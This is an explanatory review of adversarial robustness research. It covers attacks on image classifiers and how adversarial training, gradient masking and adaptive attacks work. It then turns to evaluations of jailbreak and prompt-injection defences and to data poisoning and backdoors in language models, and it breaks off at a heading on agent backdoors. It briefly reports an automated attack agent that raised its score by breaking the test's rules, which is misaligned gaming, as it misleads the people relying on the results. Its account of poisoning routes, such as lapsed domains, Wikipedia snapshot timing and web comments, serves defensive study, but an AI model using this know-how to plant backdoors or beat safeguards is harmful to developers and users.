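Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, are too linear to resist this kind of attack, and they took the success of their one-step method as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. The network was also significantly less linear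 in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

That rules out the strict version of the explanation, but the argument that small changes add up only requires the gradient to remain a useful guide over a short distance. The linear account has a bigger gap in that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

### Fragile features

A rival explanation is that the classifier has these weights because they improve its predictions. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain many faint patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label. Training only rewards correct predictions, so a classifier learns these patterns along with obvious ones, such as ears and wheels. Because the patterns are faint, a small change to the photograph can erase or reverse them.

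Using an ordinary classifier, they altered each photograph in a training set very slightly until the classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then relabelled the photograph "cat". To a person, it looked like a mislabelled dog. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on only the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new classifier got real photographs right far more often than chance. The small adversarial changes were what linked its training images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. If the changes had been meaningless noise that happened to exploit a quirk of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

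This also explains why an attack on a substitute model often works on the target, since two classifiers trained on similar photographs will pick up many of the same faint patterns. It also suggests that robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because a model that ignores fragile patterns loses useful information. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example arises this way.

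Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They considered all the images, natural or not, to which a network assigns a class such as "cat" with more than 90% probability. To sample them, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied, using

*d* = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ²

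where each *λ*ᵢ is the amount of variation in one direction. The value is 1 if all the variation is in a single direction, and equals the total number of directions if it is spread evenly.

*d* was about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that an undefended network confidently put in that class. The images it confidently classifies as "cat", for example, most of which look like noise to a person, therefore extend in nearly every direction, so a photograph of a dog is likely to have one nearby. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, showed the same pattern, and *d* was about as high for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

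The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower values of *d*, and Salvatore and colleagues found this in 18 networks. But this is a correlation, and adversarial training could lower *d* as a side effect. Their simplified model also doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed. It puts a random CIFAR-10-sized image at a distance of about 7 from a class that extends in every direction, but the largest change allowed under the standard ℓ∞ limit has a length of only about 1.7.

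### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. It searches for

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ].

For each batch of photographs, the training program runs PGD against the current weights to find changes that increase the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels.

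The inner search requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also tend to be larger and to need more data. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a task of sorting tiny photographs into ten classes, trained on 300 million images from an image generator and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

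Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The last column below includes only the models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture without adversarial training.

| Images and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
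|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, so the ordinary and robust models may differ in training method as well as in robustness. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the ℓ∞ tests also had extra training data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. The figures are averages over all the test images, and some groups of images may lose much more accuracy than others.

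A popular method called TRADES lets developers adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness through a setting, *β*. A higher *β* gives more weight to robustness, but it does not always make the model more robust. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised *β* from 3 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, both clean accuracy and robust accuracy fell, from 94.4% to 93.1% and from 71.3% to 70.7% respectively.

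### The best scores so far

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack and also shows the lowest accuracy that any credible attack has produced. The second figure matters because a defence that does well against a standard attack can still fail against one designed to beat it.

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the 8/255 perturbation limit, from Bartoldson and colleagues, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinary model on the same list had 0% robust accuracy and 94.78% clean accuracy, so adversarial training clearly improves robustness. A later method, MeanSparse, modified the leading model and reached 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

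Bunzel gives the leaderboard's top ImageNet score as 62.12% at the 4/255 limit, with 78.80% clean accuracy. This score also belongs to a MeanSparse model and comes from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lowered the method's CIFAR-100 score as well, from 44.78% to 42.25%, so the true ImageNet figure may be a couple of points lower.

Published results outside the leaderboard are higher. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, with 83.9% clean accuracy, using a model with a billion weights and more than a billion captioned images from the web. To save compute, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then trained briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Full-strength training throughout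 would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

### Scale and the human comparison

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly at first, then more slowly. The model that made PGD training popular, published in 2018, has 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. The best entry from 2020 has 65.87%, and the best from 2023 has 71.07%. Much of the later gain came from artificial training images. Wu and colleagues found that a network scored 56.9% against PGD when trained only on the original photographs, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of its training images were artificial.

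Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether more of everything would finish the job. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted the results to a formula of this type:

loss = *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b* + *E*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. *E* doesn't, so it sets a floor. (In the full version, *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the artificial images.) The fit implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best model used.

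They then looked at why the last 10% seemed out of reach. AutoAttack had left their best model wrong on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it misclassified without an attack. Three people labelled the altered versions of these images and later the originals, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

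The researchers judged 727 of the images "invalid", meaning that the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had turned the picture into something that looked like another class. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The study was very small, with only three participants, all from the research team. The attack was also aimed at the model, so the 90% figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The study's more useful finding is that the benchmark is faulty. On images this small, a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter what the picture shows, and it isn't clear that a model is right to keep the original label when that happens.

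Since then, CIFAR-10 results have fitted the forecast of slow growth. Wu and colleagues' score is only 1.3 points above the 2024 record. They used a different architecture from the one behind the forecast, and fewer artificial images, so the 2024 formula does not hold for all models. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, which could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have moved on. ImageNet looks more promising, as Wang and colleagues saw no plateau at the largest scale they tried.

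### Changes outside the limit

All these scores apply to one kind of change up to one size. The inner search in adversarial training covers only changes within that limit, so the training doesn't directly reduce the loss on others. Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with models trained only against ℓ∞ changes. These are four of the models they compared, and the last is their own.

| Weights in the model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ₂ 2 | ℓ₁ 75 |
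|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| 88 million | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| 198 million | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| 1,013 million | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Larger-scale training helped against all three. The biggest model lost almost nothing against ℓ₂ changes but still lost about 24 points against ℓ₁ changes. An ℓ₁ limit of 75 lets the attacker change 75 of the image's 150,528 numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, whereas no number changed by more than 4/255 during training.

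A sticker on a road sign is further still from what the model trained on. Suppose it covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. The attacker can choose any colours inside the square, so a single colour value can change by nearly 64 times the ℓ∞ limit, and the total change can reach 7,500, or 100 times the ℓ₁ limit. A model can therefore score well against faint changes spread over the whole image and still have no particular resistance to a conspicuous change in one corner. The sticker doesn't have to be subtle, because drivers are used to seeing stickers on signs.

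A developer can add stickers to the inner search and train against them too. This takes more computing, and the protection then covers stickers of roughly the sizes and positions the developer included. It may still not cover a tilted camera. Tilting or shifting a picture slightly makes no difference to a person, but it can change thousands of the numbers by large amounts, so it counts as an enormous change by all three measures.

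## How defences are tested and why many fail

Robust accuracy measured with an attack such as PGD is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss changes that would fool the model. Many published defences turned out to have scored well because the attacks used to test them missed such changes.

### Gradient masking

Suppose the classifier's owner adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the photograph. Moving a value from 0.51 to 0.52 then has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and the defence scores well, but the classifier is still vulnerable. Under the usual limit of 8/255, an attacker can move a value from 0.53 to 0.56, which changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, about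 three times the limit.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by design or by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how to get past it. Against a step like rounding, the attacker runs the whole system forwards, then computes the gradient as if the step had returned the photograph unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but the rounded photograph is close enough to the original that it is still a usable guide over many steps. If a defence alters the photograph at random, the gradient differs from run to run, so the attacker averages it over many runs. If a defence passes the photograph through a network so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large, the attacker can restate the problem in different variables to avoid the loop.

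"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested new attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their inventors claimed that all nine resisted white-box attackers, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, cutting it to 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them, which trained on PGD attacks, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the tests did not contradict its inventors' claims.

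The same study lists five results that should make a tester suspicious:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack should do at least as well |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can |
| Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks fail | A working search should find those changes too |
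| Some images survive even with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
| A much larger limit doesn't help the attacker | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

A defence that shows any of these signs needs a better test. Researchers also began to assume that a defence with none of them must be sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the list doesn't cover every case of gradient masking, particularly in defences that add random noise inside the network.

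### Better tests, same outcome

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. Almost no new defences were tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most gave no extra robustness.

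The successful attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. Some inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the search to maximise the wrong quantity. For example, a system may have a classifier and a separate detector that rejects suspicious pictures. If the attack maximises the sum of the two error scores, the search may settle on a picture that the classifier gets badly wrong but the detector rejects. The attack would then fail even if the search worked perfectly, and the defence would look strong.

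Several researchers combined their own defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was more robust than either method alone. But many of these combinations were less robust than plain adversarial training, because a model trained against a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a strong one.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Somebody has to read the defence's paper and code, guess where it is weak, and adjust the attack until it works. If so, the quality of a test depends heavily on the skill of the tester, who usually invented the defence.

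### GARD's shared tools

DARPA's GARD programme tried to make it easier to test defences competently. DARPA complained that existing evaluations often used simple measures of doubtful relevance to security, and wanted tests built around scenarios instead. The main result was Armory, a testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in a set scenario, then change the scenario and repeat the test. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data.

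Two other releases addressed narrower gaps. APRICOT is a dataset for testing whether physical patches fool object detectors. Google's Self-Study repository contains what DARPA (2021) calls "test dummies", defences based on common ideas that experts already know to be broken. Researchers practise on them before evaluating their own defences. The repository was perhaps the most direct response to the 2020 findings, since it aimed to improve the testers' skill.

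The tools continued in altered form after the programme ended. Two Six Technologies, one of the contractors, planned to archive the GARD version of Armory in 2024. Its successor, Armory-library, also received money from JATIC, a Pentagon testing project. IBM started ART and later gave it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

ART's developers have kept working on it. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for newer object detectors and the removal of attacks that ran only on two old software frameworks, so anyone repeating an early experiment may need an older version. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a deserialization flaw in ART versions up to 1.20.1. An attacker can exploit it when someone loads a malicious model file for a robustness test.

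### Language models and the missing limit

Researchers who study attacks on image models agree on how much an attacker may change an image and on what counts as a wrong answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that work on language models lacks agreement on either point, which makes its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Limiting how much an attacker could change an image made sense because a large change could alter the right answer. With jailbreaks, though, developers don't want a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon whatever the user types, so an attacker may use any text. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. But a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has supplied reveals no real weakness, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such prompts.

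Searching for attacks is harder on language models than on images. An attacker can change a colour value by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word, so gradients are a much poorer guide. Researchers therefore use a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Automated attacks clearly outperform people on images, but the best attacks on language models have often come from people trying things out, which leaves developers with no equivalent of PGD to train or test their defences against.

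For chatbots, whether an attack has succeeded is a matter of judgement. Most studies use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether a reply is harmful. The judge can be wrong, an attacker can fool it, and a defence that filters replies with a similar model will score well simply because the two models agree. Measuring how much a defence reduces a chatbot's usefulness is no easier, but it is necessary because a chatbot can avoid giving harmful replies by refusing every request. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result may be impossible to check a few months later.

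Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers used to study toy problems and now face the real one, which was always this difficult. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst ones. They recommend choosing some narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work and judging demonstrations of real-world harm separately. That seems sensible, although researchers have spent a decade on one such problem, defending against attackers who can change each pixel of an image only slightly, and have not solved it.

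### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of language-model defences. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added protective wording to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered the model's inputs or outputs, and some relied on a check that was meant to be hidden from the attacker.

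The researchers attacked each defence with gradient search, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search run by a language model, choosing whichever looked most promising. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take.

Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but under the new attacks most of the rates exceeded 90%. The rate for one defence, Meta SecAlign, rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. The most resistant of the filters still let through 71% of attacks. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because it counts a task as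 beaten if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

The results are better evidence about the original tests than about how the defences rank, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's own benchmark and the percentages aren't comparable. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. In one case, though, this kind of knowledge mattered less than expected. Against a defence that depended on a secret check, an attack designed without any knowledge of it succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time.

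### Counting tries and trusting judges

A high success rate can also mislead in the other direction. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that credited a new jailbreak with an 89% success rate against 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request and the old one had a single try. If each try has only a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is

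1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

In one experiment, researchers sent plain harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, without a jailbreak but with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. Another study had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a different judge.

How well a defence appears to work also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, against adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred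 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

Judges add errors of their own. If *α* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

*T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*)

where *T* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 on one system, the measured rate is 60%. With *T* = 0.76 and *F* = 0.16 on the other, it is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

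*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how large such errors get. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, from five kinds of attack on four models, and found that only 1,437 were harmful. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other widely used judges did on average only slightly better than chance. The sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so overall accuracy would be higher, but reported success rates are based on the replies that a judge flags. Attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep the best-scoring one were affected most, because they give the judge thousands of chances to be wrong.

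This is less of a worry for the twelve broken defences, because Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the attacks scored as successes had actually worked.

### Defences outside the model

Prompt injection is easier to judge than jailbreaking when the target is an agent, a model that can use tools such as email, because testers can check whether the agent sent the message. It may also be easier to defend against, because the defence doesn't have to recognise malicious text. Web developers dealt with SQL injection this way, by fixing the structure of a database command before inserting the user's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that a conventional program outside the model has to enforce the separation.

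If a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, for instance, such a program can let it read messages but not send any. A planted instruction to forward the messages then fails even if the model follows it. The paper on Progent, one such system, reports that it cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on a standard set of agent tasks. The paper on CaMeL, another such system, reports no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop, and that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

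Those figures come from fixed attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security company, tested Progent again with a small open-weight model. Progent cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The second result is encouraging but weak evidence. An attacker who knows the defence could still use the standard attacks, so a tailored attack that succeeds less often is probably not very good. The researchers used a single handwritten template for the tailored attack and say that a stronger, optimised one has yet to be tried.

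*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences harder. An attacking language model revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A filter suits this task, however, because the owner knows the secrets and can list them, which nobody can do for all harmful advice.

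Rules about actions also have gaps. An agent whose job is to send email must have permission to send it. If a user pastes in text from an attacker, most of these systems will treat it as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues also judge that the systems are better at blocking forbidden actions than at stopping private data from leaking indirectly. Some defences have therefore survived some adaptive testing, but they protect particular actions or particular data, and none makes a model refuse reliably.

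### Automating the attacker

If AI systems could do the tester's work, adaptive testing would no longer depend on a few experts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the descriptions and code of 75 image defences and asked for programs that would break them. Of these, 51 were real defences from research, in either the original researchers' code or other people's versions of it. The other 24 were simplified exercises from a Google self-study course, apparently the one that GARD distributed. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences, and the best result on the real defences was 21%. The agents ran on models that are now long out of date, so the gap between results on the tidy exercises and the messy research code is more informative than the scores themselves.

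A year later, *Claudini* (2026) had agents improve the attacks. The agents received more than 30 published methods for attacking language models, a fixed computing budget and a score to improve, and they wrote and tested new versions on their own. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best existing method succeeded on 48% of test requests and the best new one on 80%. Against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, the figures were 82% and 100%.

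The agents mostly recombined and tuned old ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier methods. They also needed the model's weights. The methods that beat Meta SecAlign had been developed on unrelated models, with no knowledge of how the defence worked, so they are stronger general attacks rather than adaptive ones in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. Their claim about automation looks much weaker than it did in 2020, but this experiment doesn't quite refute it.

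In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to raise its score by breaking the rules of the test, for example by making its attack text longer than allowed. The gains disappeared on requests it hadn't seen, so automated testing needs hidden test cases. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least survive attacks found by this kind of automated search. The case for this is strong for open-weight models, since anybody can now run the same search.

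### What a credible test needs

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an early guide for image researchers, begins with the reasons for evaluating a defence. Stopping a real attacker and measuring scientific progress are both good reasons, but they require different tests. A company may reasonably assume that an attacker can make only a limited number of queries, but a researcher who claims that a defence works in general has to assume that the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power.

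An evaluation of a defence should report the attacker's access and number of tries, and the attack should target the whole system, including any filters. Evaluators should use more than one kind of search for attacks, because one may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also recommend human attackers who know how the defence works, and ask the defence's developers to release it in a form that others can easily attack. Chouldechova and colleagues want error rates, for each model and each attack, for the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. The evaluation also has to show that the defended system is still useful.

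These tests take a lot of computation and time. One standard gradient attack on language models makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find a single string of 20 tokens. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) set out to test every defence against an attacker who knew about it, but reports that one defence could not be tested that way within its budget. Reporting the gap is better than filling it with a score from a weaker attack. Older work may be impossible to test with reasonable effort. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46.

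Tailored attacks also make defences hard to compare. If each defence faces a different attack, a lower attack success rate may mean a better defence or a less inventive attacker. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same access and number of queries, chooses the strongest of each type, and tests only defences that leave the model useful. This makes the scores comparable, but they only measure resistance to attackers with that query budget. Results on a shared benchmark are similarly limited to the conditions tested. *PIArena* (2026), a common platform for testing prompt-injection defences, found that defences that worked on one set of tasks often failed on another, and that attacks which adjusted to a defence's responses did much better than fixed ones against nearly all defences.

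Fixed attacks and equal budgets are still worth using for a first round, because a defence that fails there needs no further testing. The next step for defences that pass is an open-ended attempt to break them, preferably by someone other than the inventor. A defence that survives may still have a weakness that the testers missed, and Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a defender has to rule out every attack because an attacker needs only one that works.

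## How poisoned data changes a model and how much is needed

An attacker who poisons training data chooses some of the examples, but the owner's training program sets the weights. The attacker therefore has an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let *D* be the clean data, *P* the poison, and *θ*(*P*) the weights that training produces. The attacker looks for

min over *P* of *A*(*θ*(*P*)), where *θ*(*P*) minimises the total of *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) over *D* and *P* together.

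The inner problem is ordinary training. In the outer problem, *A* is a score that is low when the attacker gets what they want, so it depends on the kind of poisoning:

- To degrade the model generally, the attacker wants a high loss on ordinary inputs.
- To change one chosen answer, they want a low loss for the wrong answer on that input, and no change elsewhere.
- To plant a backdoor, they want a low loss for the wrong answer whenever the trigger is present, and for the right answer whenever it is absent.

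Testing a candidate poison set *P* means training a model on it, whereas an evasion attack needs only a few gradient steps per image, so attackers who poison data take shortcuts. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey, sorts published attacks partly by the shortcut they use. Some flip labels, some approximate the nested optimisation problem, and some make the poison resemble the target in the network's internal representations. Researchers who poison language models mostly skip the optimisation and write text that shows or states the behaviour they want.

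An attacker probably needs the most poison to damage a model's performance in general. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that large networks tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, but that a tiny amount of deliberately chosen poison can cause a specific mistake.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested a targeted attack by fine-tuning 12 open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack used no trigger. Across 16 versions of the attack, an average of 38.8% of poems contained the planted content, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the version that worked best on each. The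 content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks moved by about one percentage point.

### Harm from correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, every example is correctly labeled, and the attacker hides the poison in details that people checking the data cannot see. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the labels have to pass a human check.

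Suppose an attacker wants the road-sign classifier to label one particular photograph of a stop sign "speed limit". The early layers of the network turn each photograph into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and the last layer assigns a label based on that summary. The attacker takes real photographs of speed limit signs and changes them very slightly, so that their summaries resemble that of the target photograph. The altered photographs are still correctly labeled "speed limit". Training on them leads the last layer to assign that label to similar summaries, so the trained classifier also labels the target photograph "speed limit".

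The attacker has to know roughly how the network represents photographs. This is easier if the owner only fine-tunes a public network, the setting in which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists attacks of this type.

Similarly, an accurate answer in a language model's training data can mislead the model if the answer's wording follows a pattern that the model associates with something else.

### Getting poison into web data

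Much early research assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider could do it, and calculated the cost of buying lapsed domains listed in ten large image datasets. A buyer could change the pictures at those addresses, but not their captions or labels. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten.

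Their other method used Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could have edited an article just before the software reached it, and the edit would have stayed in the snapshot after editors removed it from the site.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one recent pretraining dataset, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comments on ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random web page would end up in a training set by multiplying three figures:

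0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first is the share of pages with a comment section, the second is the share of comments that survive when the page is converted to plain text, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the filters for length, language and quality. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

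Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages and tested posting only on their own servers, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. It also relies on one public set of data filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. They ruled out online advertisements as a route for poisoning because the text of ads doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

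### The 250-document result

Researchers usually describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), for example, poisoning 2% of the data raised an attack's success rate on reasoning models from 0% to over 80%. But when the dataset size is fixed, doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubles their number, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number determines the attack's success. This matters for large models because an attack gets harder as training sets grow if it needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples.

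Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in the data, and did every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

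The poison planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

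The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of tokens at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German. They saw it again in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

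A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so no amount of it teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned data.

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers tested only simple behaviours, producing gibberish and changing language, and measured them without any post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched the model's output to German. The researchers say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

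### A backdoor in an agent

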